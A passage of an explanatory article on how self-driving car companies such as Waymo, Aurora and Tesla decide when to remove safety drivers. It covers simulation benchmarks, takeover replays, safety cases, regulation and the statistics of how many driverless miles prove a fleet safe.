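Operators could make their disclosures more useful by simulating what would have happened without each override. If engineers replay 1,000 overridden scenes with the rejected trajectory and 30 end in a collision, the safety layer probably prevented about 30 collisions, and most of the other 970 interventions were precautionary or needless. Engineers would then have to count the collisions that the interventions caused, including rear-end collisions. They would also need to sample scenes without an override to find dangers that the layer missed.

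Waymo could run the same scenes in simulation with and without its validation layer and publish the difference, as the SafetyNet team did. It says that it already simulates tens of billions of miles, and switching the layer off in a driverless car on public roads would be reckless.

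## How developers decide to take the safety driver out

When a company removes the safety driver, it loses the only person who could correct the software within a second. Remote assistance can't replace the driver, because staff may connect too late, as they did in the Cruise crash. The company therefore has to predict how the car will drive alone, mostly using evidence from simulation or from miles driven with someone ready to take over.

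Developers have no common standard for deciding when to remove the safety driver. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) reports how people who test automated driving at several companies judge whether they have tested enough. Their criteria included collision-avoidance thresholds, coverage of scenarios, certification results and comparisons with human driving statistics. Two participants look for the point where more mileage stops producing surprises, though one of them stressed that it is hard to say how much road data is enough. The study concludes that companies combine such measures with engineering judgement.

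### Choosing scenarios to simulate

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tests its system's response to one kind of danger, in which someone else does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve at once. Waymo still uses this type of test, though the details may have changed since 2022.

Engineers start with a fixed vocabulary for describing a conflict, covering the type of road user, where they start and end up, the manoeuvre, the traffic signals and the road layout. They list the possible combinations and drop those that the operational design domain excludes or that can't lead to a collision. Then they compare the list with crash databases and recordings of human near-crashes, and later add any missing conflicts found in road testing.

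When Waymo prepared to expand from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, to San Francisco and central Phoenix, it used its test cars to measure how the streets differed. The cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas as in Chandler. Scenes with more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. Scooter and skateboard riders passed close by at speed 17 times as often in the new areas. Waymo therefore added scenarios in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crossing, or someone jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry.

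Speeds, angles and positions can be combined in far too many ways to test them all, so Waymo favours a broad range of conflicts over every variant of each. It also avoids filling the test with scenarios that any attentive driver would survive or that no driver could. Engineers check the mix by changing a simulated human driver's reaction time in fixed steps. If the driver's failure rate in a group of scenarios hardly changes, the group can't distinguish good driving from bad, so engineers add more scenarios to it.

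The scenarios aren't weighted by how often each one happens, so the results can't give a crash rate. The test also leaves out sensor failures and dangers that the car itself creates. A planner that had learned to ignore stop signs, as ChauffeurNet did before its designers intervened, could do well on the test and still be unfit for the road. Waymo relies on other tests to find such faults.

### A modelled driver who never looks away

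Kusano and colleagues compare the car with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and has their eyes on the conflict. They call it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Its response time follows a straight line fitted to data from human drivers:

$$t = \alpha + \beta r$$

Here $r$ is the time the surprising event takes to develop, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants. A car that swerves across suddenly gets a faster response than one that drifts across.

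Waymo makes the benchmark stricter or more lenient by changing $\alpha$. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 12 m/s, and the model driver can brake at 7 m/s². With invented values of $\alpha = 0.4$ seconds, $\beta = 0.6$ and $r = 1$ second, the model driver responds after one second and stops after 22.3 metres. If $\alpha$ is 0.7 seconds instead, the model driver hits the pedestrian at about 3.5 m/s, so Waymo's car could also hit her without doing worse than the benchmark. Waymo uses a smaller $\alpha$ for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles.

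To pass, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model driver. A collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 5% between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, or 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo applies both requirements within each group of similar scenarios, so good results with turning cars can't offset bad results with cyclists.

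Within a group of scenarios, the car may fail some that the model driver passes. Kusano and colleagues defend this because the model has an unfair advantage. The simulator runs braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, whereas a real driver has to pick one.

NIEON is a demanding benchmark, since every real driver looks away sometimes. In earlier work that Kusano and colleagues cite, Waymo substituted the model for the responding driver in reconstructed fatal crashes, which reduced the serious-injury risk by 84%. However, the test's collision count excludes impacts that affect only the rear of Waymo's car, although its serious-injury count includes them. Neither count covers a later collision with a road user who wasn't part of the original conflict. So if the car brakes too hard for a pedestrian and an uninvolved driver hits it from behind, the test doesn't count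 that collision, even though such collisions are the main harm that needless overrides can cause.

Aurora used real crashes instead of a modelled driver. According to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025*, the company examined fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route from 2018 to 2022. In 29 of them, its software could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and in simulation it avoided all 29. This shows that the software doesn't repeat those drivers' mistakes, but it provides little evidence about mistakes that only software makes, because those don't appear in human drivers' crash records.

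### Checking the simulator on a closed course

Simulated results are useful only if the simulated car behaves like the real one, so Waymo builds most of these scenarios from sensor data recorded on a closed track and runs new software on the recordings. People on the track can keep a safe distance because engineers later change the other vehicle's position or speed in the recording to make the conflict urgent. If a scene is too dangerous to stage or needs something like a tram, they generate the sensor data artificially.

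The simulator also delays each software module by its 95th-percentile running time on the road, so the simulated car doesn't react faster than a real one normally would. When the team ran the evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision score almost always changed by 1.5% or less.

Before each launch of driverless operation, Waymo repeats about 70 of the scenarios on a track, using the software it plans to release and soft dummies that the car can hit safely. The simulator passes if it meets two conditions:

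- It produces at least as many collisions as the track does.
- In most runs, the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one at the same moment, which means that it slows down no sooner.

Both conditions rightly push the simulator toward overstating risk, but they don't require the simulated and real collisions to occur in the same scenarios. A simulator that produced 12 collisions would pass against track tests that produced 10, even if it missed several of the real ones. Because the dummies represent pedestrians and cyclists, these runs also don't check how well the simulator reproduces a high-speed conflict between two vehicles.

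Aurora uses test tracks partly to collect training data that it rarely gets on the road. Its trucks drive mostly on highways, where they seldom encounter pedestrians and almost never encounter one crouching or lying in the lane. On a track, staff can safely place dummies or people in those positions and record the sensor data.

### Why takeovers are hard to interpret

On public roads, the safety driver prevents harm but also affects the test result. Suppose two fleets each drive 10,000 miles with identical software. Nervous drivers in the first fleet take over 20 times, and relaxed drivers in the second take over four times. In each fleet, two of the takeovers prevent a collision. The first fleet's takeover rate is five times the second's, although the software is equally dangerous in both.

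A takeover can also hide how well the safety layer works. If the driver brakes half a second before the layer would have acted, the company can't tell from the log whether the fallback trajectory would have stopped the car in time. It may count a failure that the layer would have handled, or miss that the layer would have failed too.

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo estimates what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. The simulator starts from the car's position and motion just before the takeover. It feeds the recorded sensor data to the software version that was driving that day, and the software continues the trip. Engineers then check whether the car's simulated path overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.

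An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a collision, because recorded traffic can't react to Waymo's simulated car. For example, a safety driver may take over to stop the car from slowing for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross. In the replay, the simulated car keeps slowing and the recorded car behind drives into it. When paths overlap, the simulator therefore replaces the other road user's recorded movements with a model of how people brake or swerve. If there is still contact, engineers estimate its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

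Waymo applied this to 6.1 million miles driven with safety drivers around Phoenix in 2019. It also counted every actual contact on those miles and on 65,000 driverless miles up to September 2020. More than 99.9% of the times that automated driving ended led to no contact in the replay. With 29 simulated contacts, that implies more than 29,000 such occasions, many of them routine, so a raw count would mostly measure events that had nothing to do with danger. The contacts divide as follows:

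| Type of contact | Actual | Only in replay |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on or opposite-direction sideswipe | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| A pedestrian or cyclist ran into the car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Counting only the actual contacts would have made the software look less than half as collision-prone as the full count does. It would also have given the wrong idea of the software's main dangers, because a safety driver can often prevent a collision at a junction but can do little about somebody driving into the back of the car. Junction collisions also tend to be worse than rear-end ones. Five of the eight most severe events in the combined record happened only in the replay.

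The replay is still an estimate. The model gives each road user one fixed response, although a distracted driver would respond later than an alert one and might turn a near miss into a crash. The recorded sensor data also becomes less accurate as the simulated car leaves the real car's path, so the method works only for the first few seconds. It can't account for dangers that the safety driver and the software both missed, if luck alone prevented a collision. Aurora also replays its drivers' interventions, but its report gives no totals.

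### Waymo's criteria for approving a release

Waymo combines this evidence in a formal review. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company holds one before any major change, such as safety-relevant software, a new area or a new vehicle. The review builds on methods that the company published in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria:

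| Criterion | What the reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and reduced those above the risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and what harm would follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from those that haven't |
| Collision avoidance testing | Results against the modelled attentive driver |
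| Predicted collision risk | Predicted collisions per million miles at each severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and predicted rates of violations |
| Vulnerable road users | Everything known about encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Coverage of situations that could injure somebody badly, and how often new ones turn up |
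| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each bug according to the worst harm it could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Whether managers have reviewed every remaining risk above "very low" |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers in service and suspend it if necessary |

Several of these assess the company's work rather than the car's driving. Risk management, for example, covers how many known problems are still open and whether staff resolve them on time.

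The criterion on impeded progress sets target rates for stops and strandings, taking into account the planned size of the fleet. It was in place before the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, when many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at once. An average rate can look acceptable even if a single event stops hundreds of cars, so the power cut suggests that the targets or the predictions didn't allow for many cars stopping for the same reason.

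Each method has an owner, who proposes targets. The Safety Board approves these targets before the review begins. Otherwise, a company under pressure to launch could adjust them to fit the results. The owners report how the release did, and a steering committee of senior managers and engineers reviews their reports and drafts a recommendation. The Board then approves or rejects the release.

The industry's main standards define safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", meaning that the risk left after all precautions is acceptable but not necessarily zero. The functional-safety standard ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context under society's moral views. Developers have to turn that definition into numbers themselves.

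The risk also depends on how much the cars drive. Suppose engineers expect a new release to cause one serious injury per 10 million miles but can't rule out one per million. If the Safety Board allows only 100,000 miles at first, the expected number of injuries is 0.1 even at the higher rate. The Board can also exclude fog or heavy rain from the approved conditions, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, or allow fewer miles in a city where the cars have driven less.

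Favarò and colleagues describe a thorough procedure at Waymo but don't publish the targets a car must meet, arguing that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. They say that the criteria are not sufficient alone, that no criterion automatically outranks the others, and that the final judgement combines the results qualitatively. A single event has blocked a release, but outsiders can't tell what Waymo would do if, say, the predicted collision rate were excellent and the results with cyclists slightly below target.

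### One claim and the evidence below it

A safety case sets out a developer's reasoning for removing the safety driver so that others can look for gaps in it. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes it as a formal explanation, with supporting evidence, of how a company determines that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver. Nuclear, aviation and rail companies used safety cases long before carmakers did.

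Aurora divides its main claim into five parts. The truck must drive proficiently, fail safely and withstand threats, and the company must keep improving and be trustworthy. One branch, for a burst tyre, could look like this, with the lowest level invented for illustration:

- The truck is acceptably safe between Dallas and Houston with nobody driving.
  - It fails safely when a part breaks.
    - It detects a burst tyre. (Evidence: track tests at several speeds and loads.)
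    - It can still steer and brake if one system fails. (Evidence: tests in which engineers switch off each system in turn.)
    - It finds a place to stop outside the traffic. (Evidence: simulated pullovers along the whole route, with a sample repeated on the road.)

The structure makes missing evidence easier to find. If nobody has tested a burst tyre on a loaded trailer, the first of the three lowest claims has a gap, and so does every claim above it. The structure also shows what changes when the safety driver leaves. Aurora's case no longer includes claims about hiring, training and whether a person can control the truck, and the company needs new claims about what the truck does by itself.

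Aurora calls a safety case "closed" when the evidence for its claims is complete, and requires this before a driverless launch. A case can still close after the software fails a requirement, if Aurora's engineers fix the problem or reduce the risk, or if the company's Safety Review Board accepts the risk. The Board consists of Aurora's senior leaders, and the published report doesn't list the risks it accepted.

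UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, lists the many topics that a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. Koopman, whose study of the Cruise crash appears above, led the drafting. The standard calls for an argument and evidence on these topics but doesn't prescribe particular tests or a maximum crash rate. A reviewer can use it to spot something a company forgot to consider, such as what happens after a collision, but still has to judge whether the company's answer is good enough.

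The usual objection to safety cases is that the developer writes the argument, gathers the evidence and decides whether it suffices. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), the safety engineer Nancy Leveson warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and recommended trying to show that it is unsafe instead. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, after a safety case had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

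Waymo tries to reduce this bias. Favarò and colleagues report that the team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, and that another internal reviewer checks the result. This should catch some errors, but they all work for the company that wants to launch. An outside assessor would be more convincing, provided that the developer couldn't choose what the assessor sees.

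### How three companies removed the driver

Waymo kept safety drivers in most of its cars for years after its first driverless trip on public roads, in Austin in 2015. By early 2020, its service near Phoenix gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5% to 10% were driverless. It ran driverless rides only on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, and not in heavy rain or dust storms. Because Waymo ran both kinds of ride in the same area, it could check its predictions on a small number of driverless miles while it collected far more miles with safety drivers. It then moved to dense city streets with a speed limit of 30 mph. By September 2026 it operated in 14 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*.

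Aurora first took the safety driver out on 27 April 2025, when it began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston after closing its safety case. Less than three weeks later, it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which had built the trucks. Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Puts ‘Observers’ Back Behind Wheel of Its Self-Driving Trucks* quotes Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, as saying that Paccar asked for this because of "certain prototype parts in their base vehicle platform". He said the truck didn't need an observer to operate safely.

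The episode shows that two companies could disagree about whether the same truck was ready, even though Aurora's safety case covers the vehicle as well as the software. It is not evidence that the software drove badly. There were earlier signs of disagreement. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) reports that somebody had removed or covered the logo of Peterbilt, a Paccar brand, in Aurora's launch photographs. A short-seller, who would profit if the share price fell, had also suggested that the two companies differed about the timing.

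Aurora's later mileage is hard to classify because of the observer's role. In Aurora's *Updating our driverless operations*, Urmson wrote that the observer would not operate the truck and that the software remained responsible for all the driving. But Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reports that the person could intervene if needed. By then, Aurora had driven roughly 6,000 miles with nobody in the front seat. Those miles came close to a real test of driverless operation, although on some trips a person rode in the back to recover the truck if bad weather stopped it. Miles driven with an observer who can take over at once are supervised miles, regardless of the company's label. They make up most of the 250,000 miles that Aurora had reached by January 2026, according to Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026).

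Aurora then changed trucks. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Aurora planned to run International LT tractors without an observer once it had tested them on a track and closed a safety case for them. Aurora launched them on 22 July 2026 and aimed to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year (Transport Topics, *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks*, 2026). *Aurora Innovation Aktie* (2026), an article on a German stock-market site, put the number built or in the fleet at just over 20 in early December, with 20 more due each week. At that pace the fleet would reach about 100 by the end of the year. In mid-2026, Paccar still had no plans to take the driver out of its own trucks on public roads (Transport Topics, *Paccar leaves drivers in autonomous trucks for now*, 2026).

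Tesla moved faster. It opened its Austin robotaxi service in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat, who could stop the car but had no steering wheel in front of them. This is a weaker safeguard than a safety driver, because stopping is the wrong response to some dangers, such as a car drifting into the oncoming lane. By early 2026, according to Elluswamy, some cars ran without such an employee. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over either.

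Tesla's normal cars had been carrying passengers in Austin for more than a year by then, and that experience is relevant to the Cybercab if the two share most of their software. But neither the Los Angeles Times nor ABC News' *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026) reports what evidence Tesla used to decide to remove the monitors, or what would have led it to keep them. Speakers at the launch said the Cybercab was safer than a human driver, but nobody outside Tesla can check that claim without a stated benchmark and the data behind it.

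### What regulators ask to see

Before a company can charge passengers for driverless rides in California, it needs approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment. A Waymo filing with the Commission shows how specific these approvals are. The DMV had approved a particular vehicle for driverless testing and deployment, and in November 2025 it approved an expanded operational design domain with a map. Waymo then had to take that approval to the Commission. New DMV rules, as first proposed in April 2025, would also require a safety case and a minimum test mileage before each stage.

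The European Union and the UN both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025). EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers vehicles that drive themselves with nobody ready to take over, ties its acceptance criteria to the system's operational design domain. A shuttle in a city centre therefore has to compare well with human driving there, rather than with a national average that includes motorways. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and can hand control back to a human, does not tie its criteria to the domain. The review also finds that neither regulation makes clear how to deal with harms that don't appear in accident statistics. The UN has since drawn up a broader regulation for automated driving, under which authorities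 examine the developer's safety management and safety case.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, who raise the national crash rate. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027 and to allow pilot taxi services earlier.

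US federal rules require the least evidence about how a vehicle drives before a launch. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) encourages but doesn't require developers to publish a self-assessment covering 12 safety topics. Aurora's report is one such assessment. The binding standards cover the vehicle and its equipment, such as brake pedals and mirrors, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. A company whose vehicle doesn't comply can apply for an exemption. In August 2026, NHTSA granted one to Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel, so that it could charge for rides in Las Vegas.

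Tesla instead certified that the Cybercab meets the standards. The day after the launch, NHTSA opened an audit query covering an estimated 1,000 of the cars, although Texas had registered only 45. The agency is examining the process and technical data behind the certification, and whether Tesla assumed that some of the standards don't apply to a car without manual controls. The audit's result won't show how well the car drives.

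NHTSA is examining Tesla's driving software in other investigations, which it opened after the software was already on the road. One covers crashes in fog, glare and other poor visibility, including a crash that killed a pedestrian. Another, according to ABC News, covers dozens of cases in which Teslas ran red lights or drove against traffic while their partial self-driving software was on. A human was still responsible for taking over in those cars.

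## What driverless miles can and cannot prove

Driverless miles provide evidence that supervised tests cannot, because nobody in the car could have prevented a crash. But road crashes in the United States kill only about one person per 90 million miles driven, so a fleet can drive many miles without a death and still be more dangerous than the average driver. A simple calculation shows how many miles a fleet must drive without a death before its record becomes informative, but driverless fleets violate most of the assumptions behind it.

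### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a fleet has crashes of a certain kind at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and one crash has no effect on the chance of the next. The chance of driving $m$ miles without a crash is then

$$P(\text{no crash}) = e^{-\lambda m}$$

At one crash per million miles, the chance of a clean million miles is 37%, and the chance of three million is 5%. The same formula puts a limit on an unknown rate. A clean run of $m$ miles has a 5% chance if $e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05$, so

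$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

After $m$ clean miles, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about $3/m$, because at any higher rate the chance of a clean run that long would be less than 5%.

Passing the test at 95% confidence doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the fleet's crash rate is below the limit. Imagine 100 fleets, of which 95 have a rate exactly at the limit and five almost never crash. About five of the 95 will pass by luck, along with all five safer ones, so about half of the fleets that pass are no better than the limit.

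Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the US research institute RAND, applied the formula to deaths. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so to match that rate with 95% confidence, a fleet needs

$$m = \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Google's fleet, which later became Waymo's, then had 55 cars and about 1.3 million miles of automated test driving. By August 2026, Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles. At an assumed 4 million miles a week, a fleet would cover 275 million in about 16 months, so RAND's estimate of the years is out of date, but the number of miles still holds.

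A death doesn't end the test, but it makes it longer. This table uses the 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026):

| Deaths so far | 95% limit on the rate after $m$ miles | Miles needed to match human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/$m$ | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.74/$m$ | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.30/$m$ | 572 million |
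| 3 | 7.75/$m$ | 705 million |

The company has to choose a row in advance. If it plans to stop at 272 million miles but extends the test to 431 million after a death, a fleet no safer than human drivers has a 5% chance of passing at 272 million miles and a 2.6% chance of passing only after the extension, so the real confidence is about 92%.

### Proving that a fleet is better

Matching the human rate is a modest goal. To show that a fleet with death rate $\lambda_f$ is better than human drivers with rate $\lambda_h$, Kalra and Paddock use

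$$n = \lambda_f \left( \frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{\lambda_h - \lambda_f} \right)^2$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and $z_\beta$ sets the chance that a better fleet will pass. $z_\beta$ is 0 for an even chance and 0.842 for an 80% chance. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the distance required.

The first column of results below comes from Kalra and Paddock, and the others are the same calculation with newer death rates. The death rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026 is NHTSA's figure, as reported by Potter in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*.

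| What the fleet has to show | 1.09 (2013) | 1.10 (2025) | 1.02 (first half of 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if nobody dies | 275 million | 272 million | 294 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 8.7 billion | 9.4 billion |
| 20% better, with an even chance of passing | 5.0 billion | 4.9 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 20% better, with an 80% chance of passing | 11.3 billion | 11.2 billion | 12.1 billion |
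| 5% better, with an 80% chance of passing | 215 billion | 214 billion | 230 billion |

At 4 million miles a week, 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years. A much safer fleet could prove it far sooner. If the cars kill 80% fewer people per mile than human drivers do, they have an 87% chance of covering 572 million miles with no more than two deaths, which is enough to show that they are better than the 2025 human rate. (RAND's formula doesn't work here, because it needs about 30 deaths to be accurate.)

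The human rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, rose to 1.38 in 2021, and then fell again. Estimates also differ by source. The National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, estimated a rate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, compared with NHTSA's 1.02. With the council's figure, a fleet would need 267 million clean miles instead of 294 million. The full-year figure is the better benchmark, because the rate tends to be higher in the second half of the year.

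### SafetyNet's 150 miles

SafetyNet's 150-mile road test in San Francisco could have established little. In Vitelli and colleagues' simulations, the planner had 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles with the safety layer on. At that rate, it would average 0.69 collisions in 150 miles, and by the same formula the chance of having none is $e^{-0.69}$, or 50%.

Even if the drive had no collisions, it would only put an upper limit of 20 per 1,000 miles on the collision rate, or one every 50 miles. It would still be evidence against a rate as high as the 91.5 per 1,000 miles simulated for the network without the layer, because at that rate the car would have about one chance in 900,000 of finishing without a collision. Showing that the rate is no higher than the 4.6 per 1,000 miles simulated with the layer would take 650 collision-free miles. Showing that it is no higher than the human rate of 190 reported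 crashes per 100 million miles would take 1.6 million. The comparison with human drivers is rough, because the simulation counted any gap below 5 centimetres as a collision.

Those figures also assume that the safety drivers never prevented a collision. If they did, the run wasn't clean in the sense that matters.

### Starting from what engineers already believe

By the time a company removes the safety driver, it has results from simulation, track tests and supervised driving. The $3/m$ rule leaves out these results, while Bayesian inference uses them to set a prior. The prior describes how likely each possible crash rate was before the driverless test, and it is then updated with the miles driven.

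The usual difficulty is that nobody can defend a complete prior. An engineer might have good reason to be 90% confident that the death rate is below some target, but no basis for saying how the remaining 10% is spread across higher rates. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) extended a method called conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only the belief they can defend, and the method uses the prior consistent with it that leaves them least confident after the test.

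Let $\epsilon$ be the target rate, $\theta$ the prior confidence that the fleet meets it, and $p$ the higher rate that the fleet has to beat. If nobody dies in the test, the worst prior has only two possibilities. The fleet has a rate of exactly $\epsilon$, with probability $\theta$, or a rate just above $p$. After $n$ clean miles, the confidence that the fleet beats $p$ is

$$C = \frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

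and solving for the distance gives

$$n = \frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{C(1-\theta)}{(1-C)\,\theta}$$

Zhao and colleagues set $p$ to the human rate of 2013 and $\epsilon$ to a hundredth of it. They calculate the distances for 10% and 90% prior confidence, and the formula gives the rest:

| Prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers | Clean miles for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe |
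|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

If we start out 90% confident that the fleet is good, the test requires 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of RAND's distance. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would pass it 47% of the time. The test only has to raise the odds that the fleet is good from 9:1 to 19:1, so most of the final confidence was there before the driving began.

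The method therefore depends on good grounds for the prior belief that the cars are safe. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that belief on a simple safety layer without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. However, even a verified layer depends on correct perception, and Waymo's safety layer is itself a learned system. The belief could also rest on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be as safe as their developers believed. But confirming that a system's fatality rate is 100 times lower than that of human drivers takes about 27 billion miles without a death, and no fleet has come close to driving that far. Zhao and colleagues call supporting such strong priors an unsolved problem. Someone who is 90% confident only that the cars are twice as safe as human drivers needs 137 million miles, instead of the 69 million needed with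 the stronger belief.

A single death also sharply increases the mileage this method requires. With the same 90% belief, the formula adapted for one death requires about 1.56 billion miles, whereas the standard test's requirement rises from 275 million to 435 million. Zhao and colleagues assume only that the death rate is at least $10^{-15}$ per mile, since a tyre can always burst. After a death, the worst prior assigns the good fleet that minimum rate, at which a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence against the fleet being good. An assessor could reduce the required mileage by justifying a higher minimum. Raising the minimum a thousandfold lowers the requirement to about 920 million miles, still more than twice that of the standard test.

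### Miles driven by earlier software

The calculations so far have treated the fleet as one unchanging driver. But Waymo says it continually collects data, retrains its models and validates them, so many versions of the software drove its 200 million miles. No release will drive far enough on its own to prove that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers. If a release lasts six weeks and covers 24 million miles without a death, the upper limit on its death rate is still 12.5 per 100 million miles, about 11 times the human rate.

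To count earlier miles as evidence for a new release, a developer has to argue that it is no worse than the old one. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much depends on that argument. They assume the 90% prior belief above and 69 million clean miles on the old release. The right-hand column of this table gives their results, and the middle column applies their formula to a case with no earlier miles.

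| Confidence that the new release is no worse | Clean miles needed on the new release, with no earlier record | The same, after 69 million clean miles on the old one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69 million | 0 |
| 99% | 79 million | 19 million |
| 80% | 194 million | about 170 million |

A doubt of 1% adds 19 million miles to the number needed. With a doubt of 20%, the old record is almost worthless, and beyond a certain distance, more clean miles on the old release even increase the number needed on the new one. This happens because the worst prior includes the possibility that the old release was nearly perfect and the new one isn't, and a long clean record makes it more likely that the old release was nearly perfect. Few engineers would find this scenario plausible, but the two beliefs they stated don't exclude it.

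The 99% would be hard to justify. If a company relied only on its release history, the zero-event rule would apply to releases instead of miles, and the company would need about 300 releases in a row with none worse than the one before. It would also need a way to tell whether any release was worse, and deaths are too rare to show that. In practice the confidence has to come from running the old and new releases on the same simulated scenes, so the value of the old miles depends on the quality of the simulator.

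A trend of steady improvement doesn't give high confidence in the latest release. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues fitted eight statistical models to 528 disengagements that Waymo had reported over 51 months, and estimated that the typical distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such forecasts can be useful for planning tests. But even if a model has predicted well so far, the latest change to the software could have made the car much worse, and the forecast wouldn't change until the next failure.

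A safety layer can partly solve this problem, because if it stays the same and catches most dangers, the overall rate may stay fairly constant while the planner changes. Zhao and colleagues treat this only as a first approximation, because a retrained planner makes different mistakes and the layer may be worse at catching the new ones.

### New cities and weather

The formula also assumes that future miles will be like past ones. Suppose a fleet has 50 times as many crashes per mile in heavy rain as in dry weather, and its whole record comes from a dry city. If it moves to a city where 5% of its miles are in heavy rain, its crash rate will be about three and a half times as high, even with the same software.

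Human drivers' death rates also vary by state, so the number of miles a fleet needs depends on where it drives. NHTSA estimates that in the first quarter of 2026 the rates ranged from 0.38 deaths per 100 million miles in Alaska to 1.60 in Mississippi. To show that it matches the human rate, a fleet needs 193 million miles without a death in Arizona (1.55) and about 610 million in Massachusetts (0.49). However, a single quarter's rate is noisy in a state with a small population (Alaska had only five deaths), and state figures include rural roads that a city taxi may never use.

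A company can avoid the assumption by judging each city separately, but it has few miles for each one. If a fleet had driven 200 million miles without a death, spread evenly over 14 cities, the upper limit on the death rate in each city would be 21 per 100 million miles, or 19 times the national rate.

Evidence from one setting partly carries over to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a move to an easier setting, where adverse conditions occur in 9% of scenarios instead of 14%. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new setting and none from the old one, the confidence that the system meets its target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to only 89.9%, and adding more of them would help very little. Failure-free scenarios in the new setting raise it much more effectively.

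### Crashes that share a cause

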